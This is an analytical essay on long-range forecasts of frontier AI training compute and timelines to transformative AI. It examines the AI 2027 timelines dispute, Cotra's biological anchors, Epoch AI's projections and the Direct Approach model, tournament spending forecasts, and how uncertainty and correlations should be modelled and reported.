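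### The dispute over the AI 2027 forecast

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a scenario in which AI soon automates AI research. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) presents the model behind its dates. The model forecasts when a company would develop a superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply. It projects METR's time horizon instead of training compute, but in both cases a quantity grows until it crosses an uncertain threshold.

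Peter Johnson, a commenter on the forecast, objected to the distribution of doubling times in the more complex of its two models. The doubling time in the later stage was lognormal, with an 80% range of 0.5 to 18 months, which gives a median of 3 months and a mean of 8. Johnson argued that such a stretched distribution made the uncertainty itself the main cause of early dates, and compared it with an inverse Gaussian.

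Changing the type of distribution makes less difference than this suggests. As Johnson acknowledged, an inverse Gaussian with the same mean and variance gives an 80% range of 0.44 to 18.7 months for the doubling time. It makes doubling times under three days about 20 times less likely, but it lowers the median from 3 months to about 2.1, so typical dates would come slightly earlier.

Reducing the spread makes a much bigger difference, and the effect depends on whether the mean or the median doubling time is held fixed. Lifland's central estimates imply about five doublings in this stage, which take 15 months at the median doubling time and 2.5 months at the 10th percentile. The doubling time could instead be given the smaller relative spread that the forecast used for the current trend, where the 80% range was 2.5 to 9 months. If the mean stays at 8 months, an inverse Gaussian puts the median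 time for five doublings at 35 months. If the median stays at 3 months, a lognormal leaves the median time for five doublings at 15 months but raises the 10th percentile from 2.5 to about 8 months. Johnson thought a change like the second would make the forecast more credible.

An inverse Gaussian suits the time a random walk takes to double once, because it describes when a random walk with upward drift first reaches a given level. But Lifland and Jurkovic were uncertain about a long-run rate, drawn once per simulation, and this first-passage argument doesn't determine how to distribute that uncertainty. A compute forecaster can avoid the problem by putting the distribution on growth in orders of magnitude per year. A lognormal doubling time, by contrast, rules out zero growth, so every path eventually reaches the compute threshold.

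The shape of the growth curve mattered more. Lifland gave a 45% probability to a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. titotal pointed out in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models* that this curve reaches infinity at a date that doesn't depend on the starting level or the threshold. The table shows the effect for Lifland's threshold, which had a median of 10 years of work and an 80% range of one month to 1,200 years. The calculation starts from a time horizon of 15 minutes and an initial doubling time of 4.5 months, and leaves out the model's other adjustments, such as AI speeding up research.

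| Required time horizon | Doublings needed | Wait with a constant doubling time (months) | Wait if each doubling is 10% shorter (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 9.3 | 42 | 28 |
| 10 years | 16.3 | 73 | 37 |
| 1,200 years | 23.2 | 104 | 41 |
| Infinite | Infinite | Never | 45 |

With a constant doubling time, uncertainty about the threshold spreads the dates over more than five years. On the accelerating curve, the same uncertainty spreads them over 13 months, so even a huge error in the threshold barely changes the date. A hyperbolic curve for training compute would also make the dates insensitive to the threshold.

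*Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* defends the curve by arguing that an AI better than humans at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, so growth must eventually be faster than exponential. It also argues that a lower starting level should come with a longer first doubling time, because the ease of doubling depends on how capable AI already is. These are reasonable arguments for eventual acceleration, but they don't establish when it would happen. titotal fitted two accelerating curves to the same data about equally well, and one reached infinity by 2030 while the other gave a time horizon of only a few months by then.

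The forecasters accepted some of the other criticisms. Fixing an error in how the code modeled the speedup of research moved the simpler model's median by nine months. All the corrections and improvements together moved Lifland's median for that model from August 2027 to November 2029, and lowered the probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to 30%. The largest single change in the May 2025 update, a 13-month delay, came from a better treatment of diminishing returns to research. None of these changes came from replacing the lognormals with inverse Gaussians.

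### What to report

A forecaster should give the probability of reaching the required amount of compute by each of several dates. The table gives these probabilities for a gap of 10 OOM. The third row assumes that growth is independent from year to year, that the drift is known, and that the required amount has a standard deviation of 3 OOM.

| Model | By year 15 | By year 20 | By year 25 | By year 30 | By year 40 |
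|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent years, known drift | Under 0.1% | 1% | 52% | 97% | Over 99% |
| Independent years, drift from 16 years of data | Under 0.1% | 7% | 51% | 87% | Over 99% |
| Uncertain requirement | 10% | 27% | 51% | 74% | 97% |
| Single draw with a spread of 0.2 | 9% | 31% | 50% | 63% | 77% |

The last two rows are similar up to year 25 but differ by 20 percentage points at year 40. From the probabilities for early dates alone, a reader could not tell whether the uncertainty came from the requirement or from the growth rate. The forecast should also give the probability that compute never reaches the requirement, or at least does not reach it within the simulated period.

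A forecast should report percentiles of compute at several dates alongside these probabilities, so that readers who prefer a different compute requirement can work out their own dates. Readers can also use the percentiles to check the forecast against actual compute long before the threshold date. If the forecaster is uncertain about the requirement, it helps to give results for a few fixed requirements as well as the combined result.

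A "most likely year" is a poor substitute for a median and range. In the first version of Lifland's simpler model, the most likely year was 2026, the median was August 2027 and the 80% range ran from October 2025 to 2039. A headline using only the most likely year would make the forecast seem much more aggressive than it was.

Finally, the forecaster should state how the model links growth in different years, and which quantities it draws once per path. For the second row of the table, a sufficient report could be:

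- Each path draws one drift, with a mean of 0.4 OOM a year and a standard deviation of 0.05, and an independent shock every year, with a standard deviation of 0.2.
- The 90% range for the gain in compute is 1.2 to 2.8 OOM after five years, 2.7 to 5.3 after ten and 7.4 to 12.6 after 25.
- The chance of having gained 10 OOM is 7% by year 20, 51% by year 25 and 87% by year 30.

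## Published long-range forecasts and how they have fared

Most published forecasts of training compute to 2050 were made to estimate when transformative AI (TAI) will arrive, usually defined as AI that would change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. The forecasters all compare projected compute with the amount needed to train TAI, but they disagree about which inputs should be random. Some use a fixed compute path, while others randomly draw one growth rate or one slowdown date for each path. None of these forecasts is more than six years old, so only their early years can be checked against outcomes.

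### A fixed path for compute

Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020) was the best-known AI forecast of the early 2020s. Cotra estimated how much compute it would take to train TAI with the algorithms of 2020, mostly by comparison with the human brain, and put a wide distribution on the answer. The other inputs were single values, which Hadshar, in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, lists:

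- The most expensive training run costs $1 billion in 2025. Spending then doubles every two years until 2040 and grows more slowly after that, up to a cap of 1% of GDP.
- The price of compute halves every 2.5 years.
- Better algorithms halve the compute requirement every 2 to 3.5 years.

Rising spending adds 0.15 orders of magnitude (OOM) a year to training compute until 2040, and cheaper compute adds 0.12, for total growth of 0.27 OOM a year. Cotra expected the largest national economy to grow by 3% a year. If spending reaches 1% of US GDP by 2050, training compute grows by about 5.7 OOM between 2025 and 2050.

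Every simulated future had the same amount of compute in 2050, so almost all of the range in dates came from uncertainty about how much compute would be required. The range was still wide, with a 10th percentile of about 2032, a median of about 2052 and a 75th percentile of about 2085.

Hobbhahn (2022), in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, argued that the model was overconfident because it used single values for the rates of price decline and algorithmic progress instead of distributions that change over time. A rough calculation supports the objection. Suppose the standard deviation is 3 OOM for the compute requirement and 0.1 OOM a year for the forecaster's error in the long-run growth rate. After 30 years, the growth error contributes another 3 OOM, and the combined standard deviation is 4.2 OOM. Independent yearly shocks of 0.2 OOM would raise it only from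 3.0 to 3.2 OOM, so the important omission was uncertainty about long-run rates.

Hobbhahn's adaptation of the model also used single values, but changed them, which brought the median forward to about 2036. Hobbhahn then widened a separate personal forecast by hand to allow for the missing uncertainty. One change was a slower fall in compute prices than Cotra expected. Hobbhahn later found that this was a mistake because it relied on chip speeds at 32-bit precision, whereas AI training mostly uses faster, lower-precision formats.

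### Errors in compute and errors in algorithms

Cotra's 2020 forecast of training compute was close to correct for 2025, partly because an underestimate of compute per dollar offset an overestimate of spending. In 2022 Cotra raised the forecast of compute per dollar in 2025 to 3.8×10^18 FLOP because newer chips were 2 to 3 times as powerful, large companies paid a third to a half of the rental price, and developers were using about 50% of a chip's maximum speed instead of a third. If those corrections account for the whole revision, the 2020 forecast was about 3 to 6×10^17 FLOP per dollar, and a $1 billion run would have used 3 to 6×10^26 FLOP. Grok 4, the largest run of 2025, used about 5×10^26 FLOP.

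The most expensive runs seem to have cost about $400 million, so Cotra's spending forecast was too high by a factor of about 2.5. Her forecast of compute per dollar was too low by a factor of 2 to 4. The 2022 revision raised that forecast too far. If Grok 4 cost $400 million to train, its developer got about 1.3×10^18 FLOP per dollar, a third of the revised forecast.

In 2025 John Crox compared the inputs to Cotra's model and Tom Davidson's 2023 successor model with Epoch AI's data and projections. Scott Alexander discussed the results in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). Effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, grew 10.7-fold a year, while Cotra and Davidson had expected about 3.6-fold. Algorithmic efficiency improved threefold a year, compared with the 1.3-fold they had expected. Their forecasts implied that physical compute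 would grow about 2.8-fold a year (3.6 divided by 1.3).

| | Forecast (times a year) | Epoch AI's figures (times a year) | Error (OOM a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical compute | 2.8 | 3.6 | 0.11 |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.3 | 3.0 | 0.36 |
| Effective compute | 3.6 | 10.7 | 0.47 |

On these figures, compute accounted for about a quarter of the error and algorithms for the rest. If the outcome is instead measured by the top five language models, whose training compute grew 5 times a year, compute's share rises to about two fifths. The post gives the figure 3.6 for both forecast effective compute and measured physical compute. If the first is a mistake and the forecasters expected slower growth, compute's share would be larger.

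Cotra based her forecast of algorithmic progress mainly on one paper on image classifiers, which found that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 16 months. She lengthened the halving time to 2 to 3.5 years, reasoning that a narrow benchmark is easier to improve on than general ability, and said that this input had received the least research. According to Astral Codex Ten, later work found that measured progress varies by a factor of ten with task difficulty and is faster on harder tasks.

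Replacing the single value with a distribution would probably not have prevented the error. Cotra's range corresponds to 0.09 to 0.15 OOM a year, and even the original 16-month figure corresponds to only 0.23, while the measured rate is 0.48. If the distribution had been centered on 0.11 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the outcome would have been more than three and a half standard deviations above the mean. Hobbhahn's objection to the forecast's width was right, but most of the error came from a central estimate that was too low.

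### A random date for the slowdown

In 2022 Epoch AI projected the compute of the largest training run to 2080, as a replacement for Cotra's compute path. It extended past growth and didn't model prices or spending separately. Each of the 10,000 simulated paths drew three quantities once:

1. A growth rate for the deep learning era, from a regression on a random resample of the models released since 2010. The resampling, or bootstrapping, gives the fitted rate a range.
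2. A slower growth rate, from a resample of older models, averaged with the rate implied by a 20-month doubling time.
3. A reversion date, when growth falls back from the fast rate toward the slow one.

Epoch based the date when growth would revert to the slower trend on three scenarios for how long developers could afford to double training compute every six months. It gave a 75% weight to about 8 more years, 20% to about 12 and 5% to about 18. After that date, the forecast assumed the slower trend would continue indefinitely, with no ceiling and no yearly shocks.

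| Year | Median (log10 FLOP) | Interval (log10 FLOP) | Width (OOM) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 25.90 | 25.33–26.14 | 0.8 |
| 2030 | 28.67 | 26.71–29.47 | 2.8 |
| 2050 | 35.26 | 31.78–38.86 | 7.1 |
| 2070 | 40.79 | 36.83–45.49 | 8.7 |

If these are 95% intervals, like the ones Epoch gives for dates, the 2050 range corresponds to a standard deviation of about 1.8 OOM. The 2030 interval is lopsided, like those in the early years of the random-slowdown example. It extends 2.0 OOM below the median but only 0.8 above it. Epoch also calculated when compute would pass the middle one of Cotra's requirements, about 10^34.4 FLOP. The median date was August 2046, with an interval from June 2039 to July 2060, which extends about twice as far after the median as before it.

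The bootstrapped range for the fast rate, like any regression interval, assumes that growth will follow the fitted line. The early intervals are especially narrow because they leave out yearly shocks.

**The printed formula.** Epoch blends the two growth rates with a weight that starts at 1, all on the fast rate, and falls toward 0. If x is the number of years since 2022 and R is the number of years from 2022 to the reversion date, the formula is

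- weight on the fast rate = e^(−x²/(2R²))

Epoch describes this weight as one half at the reversion date, when x equals R, but the weight at that point is e^(−1/2), or 0.61. It falls to one half when x is about 1.18R, which is 9.4 years if R is 8.

A more serious problem is that the formula multiplies the blended rate by all the time since 2022, so a fall in the rate also reduces the growth already counted for earlier years. With doubling times of 6 and 20 months and a reversion after 8 years, compute would only about double between 2030 and 2036, which is much slower than the slow trend. If the fast rate were more than 3.9 times the slow one, compute would shrink for a while. Adding up each year's growth separately avoids this.

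The published medians don't seem to come from this formula. The 2025 median implies a starting point of about 10^24.1 FLOP in 2022. With an 8-year reversion, the formula gives 10^29.2 in 2050, which is below the whole published interval. Even a simple calculation that keeps all the growth before a sudden slowdown gives values below the published median for most of the weight.

| Fast growth lasts | Weight | Doublings by 2050 | Compute in 2050 (log10 FLOP) |
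|---|---|---|---|
| 8 years | 75% | 28 | 32.5 |
| 12 years | 20% | 33.6 | 34.2 |
| 18 years | 5% | 42 | 36.7 |

Half the paths would have to keep the fast rate for more than 14 years to reach the published 35.26. The published medians also rise by 2.5 OOM in the 2070s, while a 20-month doubling time gives 1.8 OOM a decade. The code behind the projection may therefore differ from its description, and anyone reusing the model should check the notebook that Epoch released with it. Until someone does, the table's 2050 and 2070 figures are weak evidence about what a reversion in the early 2030s would imply.

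Grok 4's estimated training compute of 5×10^26 FLOP (10^26.70) is 3.6 times the top of the 2025 interval, so it would still be above the interval if it had been overestimated by a factor of 3. The result depends on which point in 2025 is used, however. At the start of the year, the record was Gemini 1.0 Ultra at 10^25.70 FLOP, which is inside the interval and slightly below the median.

If the entries refer to the start of each year, interpolating to September 2026 gives a median of 10^26.8 and an interval of 10^25.8 to 10^27.3, which puts GPT-6 Astra, at 10^26.97, well inside the interval. If they refer to the end of each year, GPT-6 Astra is about 2.3 times the resulting upper limit. The projection was therefore about right or somewhat low, and its early intervals were probably too narrow for a series with jumps as large as the one in 2025.

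### One spending rate per simulation

Epoch AI's Direct Approach model (2023) again uses separate inputs and treats nearly all of them as random. Each simulation draws one growth rate for spending, one for the world economy, one for gains from specialized chips and one for algorithms, and holds these rates constant across years. It also draws the compute requirement and the largest share of world output that developers would spend on a run. The model has no yearly shocks, so growth varies within a path only as the path nears its limits.

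The limits take effect gradually. If v is what spending would be without a limit and l is the limit, actual spending is l × (1 − e^(−v/l)). When v is a tenth of l, actual spending is 95% of v, and when v equals l, it is 63% of v. As with a logistic curve, most of the slowdown comes in the last factor of ten before the limit.

The main text and the appendix give different growth rates for spending. The main text gives an 80% interval of 146% to 246% a year, or a factor of about 2.5 to 3.5. The appendix uses a normal distribution with a mean of 62.7% and a standard deviation of 22.3%, which gives an 80% interval of 34% to 91%. That matches the range Epoch used before an October 2023 update, so the appendix is probably out of date.

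The difference matters most in the first two decades. The median spending limit is 0.14% of world output, or about $165 billion in 2023. If spending starts at $60 million and grows unconstrained, it reaches the limit around 2040 at the appendix's average rate and around 2030 at the rate in the text. By 2050, even growth of 34% a year brings spending within a factor of three of the median limit. Most of the variation in spending by then comes from uncertainty about the limit. Its 80% interval runs from 0.0137% to 1.46% of world output, a factor of more than 100.

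The appendix also has an apparent misprint in its formula for specialized chips. Epoch intended to cap the gains at a factor of 250, but the formula takes the larger of the projected gain and 250, so 250 becomes the minimum. A model rebuilt from the appendix would therefore start with chips 250 times too fast.

Outcomes don't clearly favor either spending range. If the cost of the most expensive run rose from $40 million for GPT-4 to about $400 million in roughly three years, it grew by about 115% a year, which falls between the two. The model's dates are harder to test because it counts TAI as having arrived when effective compute exceeds a requirement that nobody can observe. After the updates, it gave a 10th percentile of 2025, a median of 2029 and a 90th percentile of 2084 for TAI.

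### Spending forecasts from a tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) with 80 superforecasters (people with strong records in earlier forecasting contests) and 89 experts on existential risk. Participants discussed their forecasts in teams over several months. One question was how much developers would spend on compute for the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050.

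Participants made these forecasts by judgment rather than simulation, giving five percentiles for each date. Hadshar calculated that the 2024 and 2050 answers implied spending growth of 6.4% to 11% a year for superforecasters and 5.7% to 19.5% for experts. These ranges aren't ordinary intervals for the growth rate, because the lower figures are the growth rates between the two dates' 5th percentiles and the higher figures are those between their 95th percentiles. They still show that participants expected little growth, since even 19.5% is only 0.08 OOM a year.

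The median superforecaster expected the most expensive training run in 2024 to cost $35 million, and the median forecasts implied that spending would then double every 8.4 years, reaching about $300 million in 2050. The most expensive runs had already cost about $400 million by 2026.

A different question asked about the price of computing, and the median answers implied a halving time of 4.1 years. Combining the answers to the two questions gives a compute forecast that no participant made directly. The largest run would use about 2.5×10^25 FLOP in 2024, half the actual record, and then grow by 0.11 orders of magnitude a year to about 10^28.2 FLOP in 2050. Less than two years after the end of 2024, GPT-6 Astra's training compute was already more than halfway between those two levels on a log scale. The starting level was reasonable, so almost all of the error is in the growth rate.

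The participants' reasons explain the low rate. Many started from current costs and applied a modest multiplier. Some argued that the cost of the largest runs had been stuck at around $10 million for several years, that technology companies were cutting back, that developers were short of training data, or that cheaper chips and better algorithms would hold costs down. The cost of the largest runs had in fact stalled, but only briefly. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* attributes most of the growth in training compute since 2010 to higher spending, so a forecast of slow spending growth assumes that the main cause of the trend will end.

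Cotra's figure of $1 billion for 2025 was also wrong, but by a factor of about 2.5. Cotra had asked how much companies would eventually be willing to pay for a transformative model and worked backward. This suggests that forecasters should consider what developers could afford as well as what they currently spend. One comparison can't show that this method is generally better, and the method could easily have produced a large overestimate if AI revenue had been lower.

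With the median superforecaster inputs, Cotra's model gives a median of about 2090 for TAI instead of 2050. The Direct Approach model's date moves from 2036 under its original settings to 2065. In both comparisons, growth in spending was the most important of the inputs that differed.

### Noise that nearly disappears by 2050

Kumar and Manning's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts how many models will exceed regulatory compute thresholds, such as the European Union's 10^25 FLOP, by the end of 2028. It models compute growth as 4.1 times a year plus normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. The paper doesn't specify whether each simulation draws the noise once or every year.

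The noise is about 0.053 orders of magnitude a year. The choice makes little difference to a four-year forecast but a large difference to a forecast for 2050.

| Horizon | SD if drawn every year (OOM) | SD if drawn once (OOM) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 0.11 | 0.21 |
| 25 years | 0.26 | 1.32 |

If the noise is drawn every year, the 90% range after 25 years extends a factor of 2.7 either side of a median gain of 15.3 OOM. This would be far too narrow, because a single compute estimate can be off by that much. If the noise is drawn once per path, the range extends a factor of about 150 either way, which is still narrower than in most of the models above. Kumar and Manning didn't forecast 2050, so this isn't a criticism of their results, but anyone who extends their method should check which version the code uses and reconsider the size of the noise.

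They tested the method on 2020 to 2023, but those years overlap with the data used to fit it, so the test is not a true hindcast. Forecasts of the number of models can be properly tested sooner than forecasts of the largest training run. Epoch AI projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. The actual counts will be uncertain, because many developers no longer disclose their compute.

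### Compute as one input among several

In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), compute is no longer the main source of uncertainty. The model, which replaced the one behind *AI 2027*, projects METR's time horizon, estimates how much effective compute AI would need to automate coding, and simulates how automation speeds up further research. It takes the leading developer's compute as an input series, which grows more slowly as investment and chip production reach their limits. The simulations draw values for the model's parameters, some of which are correlated. For example, when AI improves quickly at coding in a simulation, it also tends to improve quickly at choosing research directions.

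The new model's median date for a superhuman coder was about five years later than the old model's. About two of those years came from a smaller effect of AI on research before that point, one from slower projected growth in compute and staff, one from including the compute that experiments need, and one from other parameter changes. The forecasters said that changes to the model had moved their views more than new evidence had.

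They also adjusted the results by hand. For full automation of coding, Lifland moved the median from late 2030 to mid-2032 and the 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085, mainly to allow for mistakes in the model and shortages of training data. Moving the 90th percentile much further is sensible, because an error in the model can matter more the longer the forecast runs. The project's rule of thumb is that a trend will last about as long as it has lasted so far. This would give the fast growth in training compute since 2010 another 16 years, which isn't enough to reach 2050.

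By November 2026 the project had changed its view again. Everyone who wrote its latest update thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. A year earlier, Lifland's 10th percentile for automated coding, which comes first in the model, had been mid-2027. The main new evidence was an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one company, so the change is weak evidence about whether the compute path was right.

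### Correlation between spending and chip prices

A forecaster who models spending and compute per dollar separately also has to decide how they move together. If their total gains over the forecast have standard deviations of a and b, and the correlation between the gains is ρ, then

- variance of the gain in compute = a² + b² + 2ρab

Suppose that over 25 years spending has a standard deviation of 2 OOM and compute per dollar has one of 1 OOM.

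| Correlation | SD of the gain in compute (OOM) | 95th percentile ÷ median |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1.7 | 710 |
| 0 | 2.2 | 4,800 |
| 0.5 | 2.6 | 23,000 |
| 1 | 3.0 | 86,000 |

The median doesn't change, but the 95th percentile is about 30 times as high with a correlation of 0.5 as with a correlation of −0.5. The Direct Approach model's published specification has no correlation between spending growth and hardware progress, so it implicitly uses the second row until spending nears its limit.

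There are good arguments for both a positive and a negative correlation between spending on chips and hardware progress. One argument for a positive correlation is that when AI earns more, developers can buy more chips and chipmakers can afford more research. Davidson's model, published by Open Philanthropy, simulates spending on training, hardware research and software research together, so a common cause can affect several inputs and the forecaster doesn't have to guess a correlation.

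Over shorter periods, the correlation between spending and compute per dollar could be negative. If demand for chips rises faster than factories can expand, prices go up and each dollar buys less compute. Some XPT participants expected cheaper chips to reduce the need to spend. A shortage of electricity would also make the correlation negative, because it would limit total compute whether developers spent more or chips got cheaper.

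A 25-year forecast depends more on the correlation between long-run growth rates than on the correlation between one year's prices and spending. A positive value seems more likely over that period, since factories have time to expand and the same boom or slump can affect budgets and research for years. A range of 0 to 0.5 is reasonable, though no published estimate seems to support a precise figure.

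Forecasters can also project compute directly, as Epoch did in 2022. The historical growth of compute already includes whatever correlation its components had. But a direct projection can't include limits that apply only to spending, and it assumes that the components will move together in future as they did in the past.

### What a few years of outcomes can test

Two models can make similar forecasts for five years ahead and very different ones for 25. In the running example, estimating the drift from 16 years of data gives a standard deviation of 0.51 OOM after five years and 1.6 OOM after 25. If the forecaster instead judges the drift 90% likely to be between 0.2 and 0.6, the standard deviations are 0.75 and 3.2 OOM.

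If compute grows by exactly the expected 2 orders of magnitude in five years, that outcome is only 1.5 times as likely under the narrow model as under the wide one. If it grows by 3 orders of magnitude, that outcome is 1.9 times as likely under the wide model. Someone who initially thought the two models equally plausible would end up about 60% confident in the narrow model in the first case and about 65% confident in the wide model in the second, even though the choice of model doubles the width of the 25-year range.

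Some assumptions are still untested. Most of the width of Epoch's 2050 interval should come from the reversion date, and its three scenarios put that date around 2030, 2034 and 2040. Training compute up to 2026 can test the fast growth rate but not the 75/20/5 weights.

It takes many separate forecasts to check whether 90% intervals contain the outcome 90% of the time. With ten independent tests, a method whose intervals contain only 70% of outcomes would still have a 15% chance of getting at least nine right. Ten tests over separate 25-year periods would take 250 years. Comparing several forecasts with the same training runs doesn't provide independent tests, because one unexpected boom can make all of them too low.

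Early outcomes can show that a forecast is wrong much more easily than they can show that it is right. When spending passes a forecast's 2050 median in 2026, the growth rate behind that forecast is almost certainly wrong. But a forecast might still miss a slowdown in the fifth year even if compute stays near its median for the first four.

The forecasts' disagreement with one another gives another indication of how wide a 2050 range should be.

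| Forecast | Growth, 2025–2050 (OOM a year) | Gain (OOM) |
|---|---|---|
| XPT superforecasters, combining median spending and prices | 0.11 | 2.7 |
| Cotra, 2020 | 0.23 | 5.7 |
| Epoch AI, 2022 | 0.37 | 9.4 |
| *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, extended to 2050 | 0.61 | 15.3 |

The first and last rows use their sources' rates in ways the forecasters didn't intend, and outcomes have already shown the first to be wrong. Even so, Cotra's path and the extended recent trend differ by 9.6 OOM, which is more than the 7.1 OOM width of Epoch's interval for 2050. All four rates came from people who had studied the evidence, and outcomes before the 2030s are unlikely to show which of the three remaining rates is closest.
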